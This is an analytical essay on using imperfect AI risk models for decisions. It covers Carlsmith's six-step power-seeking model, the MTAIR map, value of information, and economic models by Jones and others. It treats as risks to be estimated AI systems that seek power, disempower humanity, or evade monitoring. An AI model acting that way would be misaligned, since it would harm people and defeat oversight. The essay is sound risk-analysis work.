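# When an imperfect model of AI risk can usefully inform a decision

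## What it means to use a risk model without believing its numbers

A risk model is an explicit set of assumptions that turns inputs into a probability or size of harm. Actuaries build risk models for floods and can check the results against flood records. Governments, AI companies and funders now want risk models for artificial intelligence, but nobody can check those models the same way because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can show that an untested risk model is valid, but waiting for the events that would test it defeats the purpose of having one.

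The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk but, according to Jackson and colleagues, largely leave the method open. Suppose an official has to decide this year whether to require a costly safety measure. The only available risk model puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Most of the experts the official consults reject that figure, some because they think it is far too low and others because they think it is far too high. Whether the official can legitimately use the figure without believing it depends on what they do with it.

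The usual way to base a choice on probabilities is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A $2 million measure that would remove a 5% chance of a $100 million loss saves $5 million in expectation, so it is worth buying.

The precaution is also worth buying if the probability is 3% or 40%. Two experts with those estimates disagree widely about the risk, but they agree on the purchase if they both accept the two dollar figures. The break-even probability is 2%. Above that, the precaution is worth its cost, while at 1% it loses money. A risk model is decision-relevant if it can change which option is best or show that no plausible value would change it, and an inaccurate model can sometimes do either.

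### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project stated this idea directly in 2021. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, with initial funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an attempt to show the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk, and the disagreements over them, in one map. The team started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

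The map is a network of nodes and arrows. Each node is a hypothesis or a disputed quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Inputs such as progress in computer hardware and races between developers lead to questions about how and when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. Safety research is another input. The arrows end at two kinds of failure. In one, an AI system or a coalition of systems gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes a catastrophe. In the other, people gradually lose control without any system or coalition gaining such an advantage.

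The team planned to collect probabilities for the nodes from experts, then run the network many times with randomly drawn values (Monte Carlo simulation) to get probabilities for the failures. Users who disagreed with an expert's value could enter their own. The team argued that even if nobody accepted the outputs, the "indicative values" could still be used in analysis tools and formal decision techniques. An indicative value is a number from a risk model that people use to explore or compare choices without claiming that it is accurate.

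The project's own example is how the payoff from investing in an alignment strategy would change if hardware progress accelerated. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The map divides a large AI project's budget by the price of computing to get the computing power the project can buy each year, and uses the result in estimating when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Another part of the map compares that arrival date with the date by which a line of safety research would yield a usable method, and the research succeeds only if it finishes first. Faster hardware brings the arrival date forward but has little effect on the research date, so a funder can conclude, without believing either date, that slow research programs would lose value relative to quick ones.

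Several kinds of technique could take such values:

- Sensitivity analysis varies a risk model's inputs or structure to see which changes alter the result or the choice.
- Value of information is how much better one can expect a choice to turn out if one learns something before choosing.
- Other methods suit deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Some compare options by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Others search for a robust option, one that does acceptably well under many different models, whether or not it is the best under any of them.

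All this was more a plan than a result. The online series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* presented a preliminary version of the map and asked readers for corrections. One of its posts, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, reports that the team had so far tried its methods for questioning experts only internally. The team did not rush to collect numbers, because two experts who give dates for high-level machine intelligence may mean different things by the term, or one may reject the concept, and the average of their answers would then be meaningless. So the first exercise had people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into piles and explain the piles.

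The same post explains why the project uses numbers at all. The team concedes that long-term forecasts about AI are extremely unreliable, but argues that anyone who funds one research program over another is already acting as if some outcomes were likelier than others, whether or not they state the probabilities. This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid guessing. It is less convincing to an official who suspects that experienced judgment, however vague, beats a bad model, because an explicit guess is easier to criticize than an unspoken one but can still be less accurate.

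### Carlsmith's six steps

A smaller risk model makes it easier to see where such numbers come from. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route to catastrophe into six steps. It gives each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have come true. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

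| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
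| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. Multiplying the six values gives the right probability if each value is right, because the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given A and B.

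Carlsmith rounds his estimate to 5% and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put low and high values into the six steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also drifted between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering. In May 2022, thirteen months after the report's date, he raised the estimate to above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic destroys the future of the human species, which is a broader claim than the six steps cover.

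Other people's estimates were much further away. Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney kept the six steps, changed the values and got 3.5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to how the steps divide the problem and estimated above 77%.

### Where the errors come from

Tarsney disputes the input values, and errors in these are the easiest to fix. The 65% for the first step is a forecast from 2021, and Carlsmith encouraged readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. Jackson and colleagues now count the autonomous execution of complex multi-step plans among the capabilities of current AI, so a value close to 100% looks more sensible. Using 100% and leaving the other five values unchanged raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. When nobody knows what value to use, one can enter a distribution over probabilities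 instead of a single number. The distribution expresses second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a probability should be, and the MTAIR team planned to record experts' confidence this way.

Structural error comes from a risk model's form or from what it omits, so better input values cannot fix it. A common example is treating parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models do this and that modelers can rarely justify it, because an AI system with valuable skills for writing malware probably has them for evading detection too. Suppose that a cyberattack has four steps, that an amateur can manage none of them alone, and that an AI system has a 50% chance of getting the amateur through each. If the four chances are independent, the amateur completes the attack with a probability of about 6%. If a system that can handle one step can handle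 them all, the probability is 50%. Uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system, is therefore eight times as large in the second risk model as in the first, even though their inputs are identical. Modeling the correlations properly is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

Carlsmith's steps avoid this problem in principle, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. But he points out that people may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. He also worries that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list of steps would produce a lower product whatever the subject. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three steps and again got about 5%. But he was already used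 to thinking in six steps, and he doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias.

Soares's objection would remain even if both worries were fully resolved. He holds that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. On this view, one should list the requirements for a good outcome and multiply their probabilities. Six requirements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, leave a 26% chance of survival. If people's probabilities were consistent, a list of the steps to catastrophe would imply the same risk, but they are not, so the choice of list can determine whether the answer looks reassuring.

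Missing pathways are also a structural error, but they bias the total in a known direction. A route to catastrophe that the risk model leaves out can only add to the probability, so if the included values are sound, the result is a lower bound. Carlsmith says this about the probability he gets by multiplying his own estimates. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second step. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and nothing for catastrophes that do not center on AI systems seeking power.

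That last exclusion may be large. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, tried to cover every kind of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It estimated that if someone develops AGI by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe is about 12%, including about 6% from loss of control. These figures are as disputable as Carlsmith's, but if they are roughly right, a risk model confined to loss of control misses about half the total risk.

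### Accepting, comparing, and keeping only the structure

An official who accepts the model's output acts as if the chance of catastrophe were 5%. Every error described above then carries over fully into the decision, and Carlsmith himself advises against putting much weight on the figure.

Indicative use requires less confidence in the model's numbers. Suppose that measure A would cut Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 30%, that measure B would cut the fifth from 40% to 36%, that they cost the same, and that neither affects any other step. A cuts the total risk estimate by a quarter and B cuts it by a tenth, whether the total is 1% or 40%, because the other four values cancel out of the comparison. An official with money for only one measure can therefore choose A without believing any of the totals, although whether A is worth its price does depend on the level of risk. Jackson and colleagues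 similarly point out that two risk models used side by side may give very different figures for annual damage but rank the interventions in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy does.

However, a missing pathway can reverse the ranking. Suppose, using the contest entry's figures of 6% for loss of control and 6% for everything else, that B also removes a quarter of the "everything else" risk. A then reduces risk by 1.5 percentage points and B by 2.1. Refining the six original values would not have revealed this.

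People can also use a model's steps without its numbers. Two people who both call AI dangerous may discover that one worries about the third step and the other about the fifth, so the first turns to research on building safer systems and the second to ways of containing a failure already under way. Carlsmith says his main hope is to lay out the arguments for productive debate, not to push a particular number. The MTAIR team thought its conceptual model might be worth more than any estimates. Jackson and colleagues find that building a risk model helps even before anyone quantifies it, because the work exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks on the path to harm. Bad input values don't affect this use of a model, but a missing pathway does, because people who plan from a list of dangers tend not to prepare for those it omits.

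The same risk model can therefore be good enough for one use but not another. Adequacy for purpose means judging a model by whether it serves a stated use rather than by its overall accuracy. A risk model that covers half the routes to harm may be good enough to rank measures that act on those routes. But nobody should use it to certify that an AI system stays below a safety threshold, because certification needs an upper bound on the risk, and a model that omits routes to harm gives at best a lower bound.

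## How a rough probability can settle a choice

An official deciding whether to buy a particular precaution needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability. The official doesn't need the upper bound on risk that certification requires.

### Deriving the break-even probability

Let p be the probability of harm without the precaution, r the share of that probability that the precaution removes, L the size of the loss, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth buying if

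p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L).

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and halves the chance of a 100-unit loss, where a unit is a billion dollars or any other measure that applies to both. The break-even probability is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

| Probability of the loss | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with the safeguard | Better choice |
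|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 | Do without |
| 6% | 6 | 5 | Buy |
| 15% | 15 | 9.5 | Buy |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | Buy |

Suppose the official has two equally credible risk models, one giving 6% and the other 30%. They differ by a factor of five, but the official should buy the safeguard whichever is right, so a study that settled the question would not help with this decision. It could help with a different one. If the safeguard cost 10 units, the break-even probability would be 20%, and whether to buy it would depend on which model is right.

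### What it is worth to find out

If the two models give 1% and 15%, they lead to different choices. Weighting them equally gives an 8% chance of the loss. The expected cost is 8 units without the safeguard and 6 units with it (2 for the safeguard and 4 for the remaining risk), so an official who has to choose now should buy the safeguard.

An official who could learn which model is right before choosing would expect a lower cost. If the risk were 1%, they would skip the safeguard and expect to lose 1 unit. If it were 15%, they would buy it and expect a total cost of 9.5 units. The average of the two is 5.25 units, 0.75 less than the cost of choosing now. This difference is the value of information, the most the official should pay for any study of the question.

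Ronald Howard of Stanford worked out this way of valuing information in 1966, and the article *The Value of Information in War* credits him with inventing the theory. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Under his assumptions, learning the rivals' lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. An analyst can use the same kind of comparison to decide which part of a risk model to study first, and a forecasting team can use it to decide which questions to ask.

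Wrongly skipping the safeguard is a bigger mistake than wrongly adopting it. If the official trusts the 1% model and skips the safeguard when 15% is right, the expected loss is 15 units instead of 9.5, or 5.5 units more. Trusting the 15% model when 1% is right adds only 1.5 units. The official would need to be about 79% sure of the 1% model before skipping the safeguard made sense. This means the official also doesn't need exact weights for the two models, which nobody has a good method for assigning.

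Real studies make mistakes, and a study's value drops quickly as it becomes less reliable. A study that picks the right model 90% of the time is worth 0.4 units. One that is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.05, because a finding in favor of the 1% model would leave the official with a probability of 3.8%, just under the break-even point. Below about 79%, the study is worth nothing, because the official would buy the safeguard whatever the result.

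Waiting for a study also reduces its value. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years and the official goes without the safeguard until the study is finished. A one-year wait halves the value of even a perfect study, to 0.375 units. A two-year wait reduces it to zero, so the official should buy the safeguard now if the study would take longer than that.

### Information that makes a choice worse

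None of the values above is negative, which follows from a general result that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Suppose one source of information is a noisier copy of another, meaning that someone could reproduce it by adding random errors to the better source. Then anyone who maximizes expected value does at least as well with the better source, whatever decision they face. Having no information is like having a copy that is all noise, so free information cannot hurt an expected-value maximizer, who can always ignore it and choose as before.

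The result depends on the user knowing how reliable the source is. Suppose a study picks the right model, out of the two that give 1% and 15%, only 60% of the time, but the official believes it does so 95% of the time. If the study picks the 1% model, the official calculates a probability of 1.7% and skips the safeguard. The correct figure is 6.6%, well above the break-even, so skipping the safeguard brings an expected loss of 1.3 units. The study picks the 1% model half the time, so it leaves the official 0.65 units worse off on average than no study at all, which is almost as much as a perfect study would have gained. An official who knew the study was 60% reliable would have ignored it and lost nothing.

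This is a serious problem for AI, because no model of AI catastrophe has a track record that would let us measure its reliability. An official can assign probabilities to different levels of reliability. If 60% and 95% seem equally likely, the official should treat the study as 77.5% reliable, which is too low to act on in this example. But nobody can check those probabilities against a record either, and an official who is too impressed by risk models in general will overestimate the study's reliability.

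### One poor forecast, three users

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to work out what a forecast is worth. The model is the break-even calculation for someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L completely. That person should pay whenever the probability of bad weather is above C / L. People have different costs and losses, so a forecast's value depends on who uses it.

A hypothetical forecaster works in a region with frost on 20% of nights, and issues a warning before 60% of the frosts and 20% of the frost-free nights. More than half of these warnings are false alarms. The forecaster is right on 76% of nights, while someone who always predicted "no frost" would be right on 80%. The chance of frost is 43% after a warning and 11% without one. The table shows the expected nightly cost for three fruit growers who would each lose 100 units to an unprotected frost.

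| Cost of protecting the crop | Best policy without the forecast | Expected cost of that policy | Expected cost of following the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always protect | 5 | 9.4 |
| 25 | Never protect | 20 | 15 |
| 60 | Never protect | 20 | 24.8 |

The grower whose protection costs 25 saves a quarter of the expected cost by following the forecast, even though it is less accurate than predicting "no frost" every night. No forecast from this source would change what the other two growers do, because protection that costs 5 is worth buying even when the chance of frost is 11%, and protection that costs 60 isn't worth buying even when the chance is 43%.

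In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to X-ray images of welds. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British safety standard.) They trained an image classifier to detect defects. Its 15 errors on 246 test images included passing 7 of 45 porous welds and 2 of 64 cracked ones as sound. They then compared two inspection schemes. In the first, a person inspects every weld, at £350 each. In the second, a hybrid, a person inspects only the welds the classifier marks as having one of the two more dangerous defects. To give the classifier a hard test, they assumed the human inspector never errs.

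The share of sound welds determines which scheme has the lower expected cost. If porosity is the only defect, the hybrid scheme costs less on average when more than 82.4% of the welds are sound. If cracking is the only defect, the threshold is 87.2%. A builder who expects about 95% of the welds to be sound can adopt the hybrid scheme without a precise estimate. At 85%, the builder would have to find out which defect is more common.

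### Estimating only as finely as the decision needs

Aryeh Englander, one of the leaders of the MTAIR project, has described a procedure for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe that follows the same logic. Englander's starting point is that the probability matters in policy because people who think it is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. The procedure has five steps:

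1. Find the decision thresholds, the probabilities at which the preferred choice would change.
2. Find a plausible range for the probability, using a weighted combination of expert judgments, risk models and whatever data exist. Englander leans towards a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number.
3. Decide whether more analysis is worth its cost. If the thresholds are 10% and 90% and every plausible estimate lies between them, stop. Otherwise, estimate the value of information.
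4. Split the question into parts that different specialists can estimate, as Carlsmith did with his six steps.
5. Ask of each part whether a better estimate would change the decision, use sensitivity analysis to find out, and split that part again if it would.

For the safeguard, step 1 gives a threshold of 4%. A range of 6% to 30% is entirely above the threshold, so the work ends at step 3. A range of 1% to 15% includes the threshold, which justifies spending up to 0.75 units on finding out more.

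Carlsmith's risk model illustrates the last two steps. Suppose the 100-unit loss is the catastrophe he describes. His range of about 1% to 40% includes the 4% threshold, so the analysis has to continue. With his first value updated to 100%, the product is 7.9%, and any one of the other five values would have to fall by about half to bring it below 4%. The last value, 95%, seems unlikely to be as low as 48%. But the third, the 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, could easily be 20%. An analyst with a month to spend should therefore study the third value rather than the last. Lowering two of the values by 30% each would also reverse the choice.

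Englander considers the thresholds much harder to set than the procedure makes them look, because they depend on how much risk people will tolerate. Splitting the question is also hard. The MTAIR team tried to do it exhaustively, without numbers, and published a 147-page report that was still incomplete. That is a good reason to check first whether the decision needs the extra detail.

### Jones on growth and extinction

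In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when the economic gains from advanced AI would justify a risk of human extinction. Jones's September 2023 draft sets out a simple model in which AI raises consumption per person at a rate g, but each year of use also carries a probability δ of ending the world. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With growth of 10% a year, the break-even risk is 10% / 6, or about 1.7% a year.

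Jones tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, values he describes as "completely made up". They fall on opposite sides of the break-even. At 2% it is best never to use the AI, while at 1% it is best to use it until people are rich enough that v has risen from 6 to 10, and then stop.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. With γ = 1, Jones finds it best to use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, for a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. The value of γ therefore makes a large difference to someone who accepts the 1% figure, but none to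 someone who accepts 2%.

Jones's November 2023 working paper also has a model in which the whole risk, δ, comes at once, when people adopt the AI. If U₀ is expected welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with AI provided humanity survives, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U₁ exceeds U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀ / U₁. Without AI, consumption in the model grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk under different assumptions about what AI would bring.

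| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, the size of the economic gain hardly matters. Even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only a point or two, because wellbeing is already fairly close to its ceiling. This is the most robust result in the table, and it is useful because people can decide how much risk to accept without first agreeing on how much growth AI would bring.

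The medical assumption matters far more. The ceiling on consumption does not apply to longer lives, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to above 25%. An official who accepts a γ of 2 or 3 and thinks the extinction risk is between 8% and 25% should reject the AI if it brings no medical gains and accept it if it halves the death rate, wherever in that range the risk lies. A better estimate of the risk within that range would not change the decision, but a better estimate of what AI will do for medicine could settle it.

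Giving more weight to the future widens the gap. In the infinite-consumption case, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1% for γ = 2 and 0.9% for γ = 3 if AI doesn't raise life expectancy. If AI halves the death rate, the same discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%.

I would not use any of these cutoffs as a policy limit, and Jones doesn't propose doing so. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. It also omits the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause and allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risk.

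### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop the AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. If s is the share of GDP spent on this, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's rough low values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption (about $10 million) for the value of a life. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so spending would be a little under 2% of GDP.

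In the full model, some of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each extra dollar removes less of the rest than the one before. With Jones's baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how that amount changes when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
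|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%; 23.2% if it is 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% if the share is 20%; 20.8% if it is 80% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% if the part is 20%; 12.5% if it is 80% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
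| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% at 5 years; 10.2% at 20 years |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The simulations put no value on future generations.

The runs with zero spending combine a low risk with ineffective precautions. By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when

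ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a share of annual GDP. At the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk, the value of a life or either measure of effectiveness falls by more than about two-thirds, the case for spending anything disappears.

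Each run finds the best spending for a government that knows the inputs, but no real government knows them. It has to pick one level of spending, and should pick the one with the best average result across the runs. In the safeguard example, the best spending is 0 units under the 1% model and 2 units under the 15% model. The average, 1 unit, doesn't buy the safeguard, and someone who doesn't know which model is correct should spend 2. For the same reason, 8.1% is not the best budget for a government that is uncertain about the inputs, and the 33.1% is not a one-in-three case for doing nothing. If the inputs vary independently, the expected benefit of the first dollar is about as high as at the baseline, so spending something is better than spending nothing.

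The case for spending something is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular percentage. Jones similarly says in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he cannot give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) questions the value of life in Jones's calculation by looking at what the United States spends on deflecting asteroids, another extinction risk. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending reduced the ten-year probability of losing the US population by 0.0012 percentage points, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the years of life remaining when the risk arrives. Using her figure in his condition lowers the 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending falls to zero. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny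 probabilities hard to judge and that countries may leave the spending to one another, and she doesn't conclude that Americans should value their lives so little. But her figure lies far outside the range that Jones simulated, so his result depends on accepting the official value of life rather than the one implied by government spending.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a specific package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, rather than estimating an ideal budget. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's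 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%, which is still more than the package's expected cost.

On their numbers, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. They defend their figure of 0.1 points by imagining an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is 0.5 points. They write that it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value", which is true of their calculation. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk at about 1.85% for the decade, so the package would have to remove only about 3% of that risk to break even. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it, which is a much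 bolder claim.

Their budget averages $40 billion a year, about an eighth of the 1% of GDP that Jones's model usually supports. At most $10 billion of the ten-year total goes to AI, and most of the rest goes to pandemics. Their result is therefore easier to accept than Jones's, but it is little help in deciding how much more than $10 billion to spend on AI.

Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't make a precaution the best use of the money either. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), which discusses Jones's paper, points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the value Jones assigns to a life. The cost in a break-even calculation should reflect what else the money could have done. If the 2 units spent on the safeguard could prevent 10 units of loss elsewhere, the safeguard's real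 cost is 10 and the break-even probability rises from 4% to 20%.

### When nobody knows how well the precaution works

The main objection to all these calculations is that the reduction in risk is as uncertain as the risk itself. Another commenter on the same post asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and worries that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off, since people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. Danial Lashkari, discussing Jones's paper, also asks what the investment would consist of. Most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it, so safety spending is hard to treat as a separate purchase.

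The break-even probability of 4% in the safeguard example assumes that the safeguard halves the risk. If it removes only 10% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 20%. If it removes less than 2%, the safeguard isn't worth buying even if the loss is certain without it.

This changes what the official can conclude from the models that give 6% and 30%. Under either model, the official should buy the safeguard if it removes more than a third of the risk and reject it if it removes less than about 7%. Between those figures, the choice depends on which model is right. If the safeguard removes 10% of the risk, for instance, finding out which model is right is worth 0.5 units, when it was worth nothing before. A wide range of acceptable probabilities is therefore reassuring only if the official also has some idea of how much of the risk the safeguard removes.

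Uncertainty about the safeguard's effect doesn't automatically weaken the case for it, though. Suppose it is equally likely to remove all of the risk or none of it. Its average effect is still one half, and the break-even probability is still 4%, as long as its effectiveness is independent of the level of risk.

For AI, the size of the risk and the effectiveness of a safeguard are probably related. The risk might be high because alignment is very difficult, in which case a given safeguard would probably do less. Take the models that give 1% and 15%, and suppose the safeguard would remove half of the risk in the first case but only a tenth in the second. The official should calculate the benefit under each model and then average the results. The benefit is 0.5 units under the first model and 1.5 under the second, for an average of 1, which is less than the cost, so the official should not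 buy the safeguard. Multiplying the average risk (8%) by the average effect (30%) would wrongly give 2.4 units, which is more than the cost. Jones's simulations draw the risk and the effectiveness of spending from separate distributions, so they could overstate the benefit in the same way.

The chance that a safeguard might backfire also lowers its expected value. Suppose a safeguard has a 70% chance of halving the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by half. On average it removes 20% of the risk, which puts the break-even probability at 10%. If the 1% and 15% models are equally credible, the average risk is 8%, which is now too low to justify buying the safeguard. Learning which risk model is right would be worth 0.5 units, while learning whether the safeguard works would be worth 1.4. An official with money for one study should therefore test the safeguard, which may also be easier. Without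 waiting for a catastrophe, engineers can check whether a monitoring system catches an AI system that is trying to evade it, although a successful test wouldn't establish how much the monitoring reduces the overall risk.

All of this still requires an average effect and some view of how it varies with the risk. Lashkari raises the possibility of instead judging each option by its worst plausible probability, one of several decision rules that use no single probability. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley argue that the measures they propose would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks about as damaging as COVID-19, which happen roughly once a century and cost the United States around $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of such an outbreak from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost, even if they did nothing about larger catastrophes. Similarly, if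 an AI safeguard prevented enough ordinary fraud or hacking to cover its cost, the official could buy it without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

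## Formal methods for choosing when no probability is agreed

An official who averages over several risk models must weight each one, and under deep uncertainty the parties may never agree on the weights. Several formal methods don't need weights. Suppose the chance of a 100-unit loss from a new AI system is 1% under one risk model, 8% under a second and 30% under a third. The official can take no action, buy the safeguard from the earlier examples (2 units to halve the risk), or delay the system's release, which costs 10 units and cuts the risk by 90%. The table gives each option's expected cost under each model, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much an option's expected cost exceeds the lowest expected cost under the same model.

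| Option | 1% model | 8% model | 30% model | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 (0) | 8 (2) | 30 (17) | 30 | 17 |
| Safeguard | 2.5 (1.5) | 6 (0) | 17 (4) | 17 | 4 |
| Delay | 10.1 (9.1) | 10.8 (4.8) | 13 (0) | 13 | 9.1 |

The official should begin by dropping any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) points out that almost everyone who studies decisions accepts this step, and that it needs no probabilities. For example, the official would drop a safeguard that halved the risk for 3 units, because the one in the table halves it for 2. All three options in the table remain, since each has the lowest expected loss under one of the models: no action when the risk is below 4%, the safeguard between 4% and 20%, and delay above 20%.

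### Worst-case choice and minimax regret

The worst-case rule, or maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The official lists the options, the possible states of the world and the value of each option in each state, then chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table the highest costs are 30, 17 and 13, so the official should delay.

This works only because the table treats each risk model as a state and compares expected costs. Suppose the official instead treated "the loss happens" and "the loss doesn't happen" as the states. None of the options rules out the loss, so the worst-case costs would be 100 units with no action, 102 with the safeguard and 110 with delay. Minimizing the worst-case cost, which sounds like the most cautious rule, would then mean doing nothing, because precautions only add to the cost when the loss happens anyway.

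Even with expected costs, the rule leaves most of the table unused. Every option costs more as the risk rises, so the official chooses as if certain that the 30% model is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that the rule's decisions are often too conservative.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a related legal principle, Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, to AI. It argues that the worst case is bad enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the threat. Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the methods that minimize costs. This approach rules out doing nothing, but it doesn't determine whether to buy the safeguard or delay.

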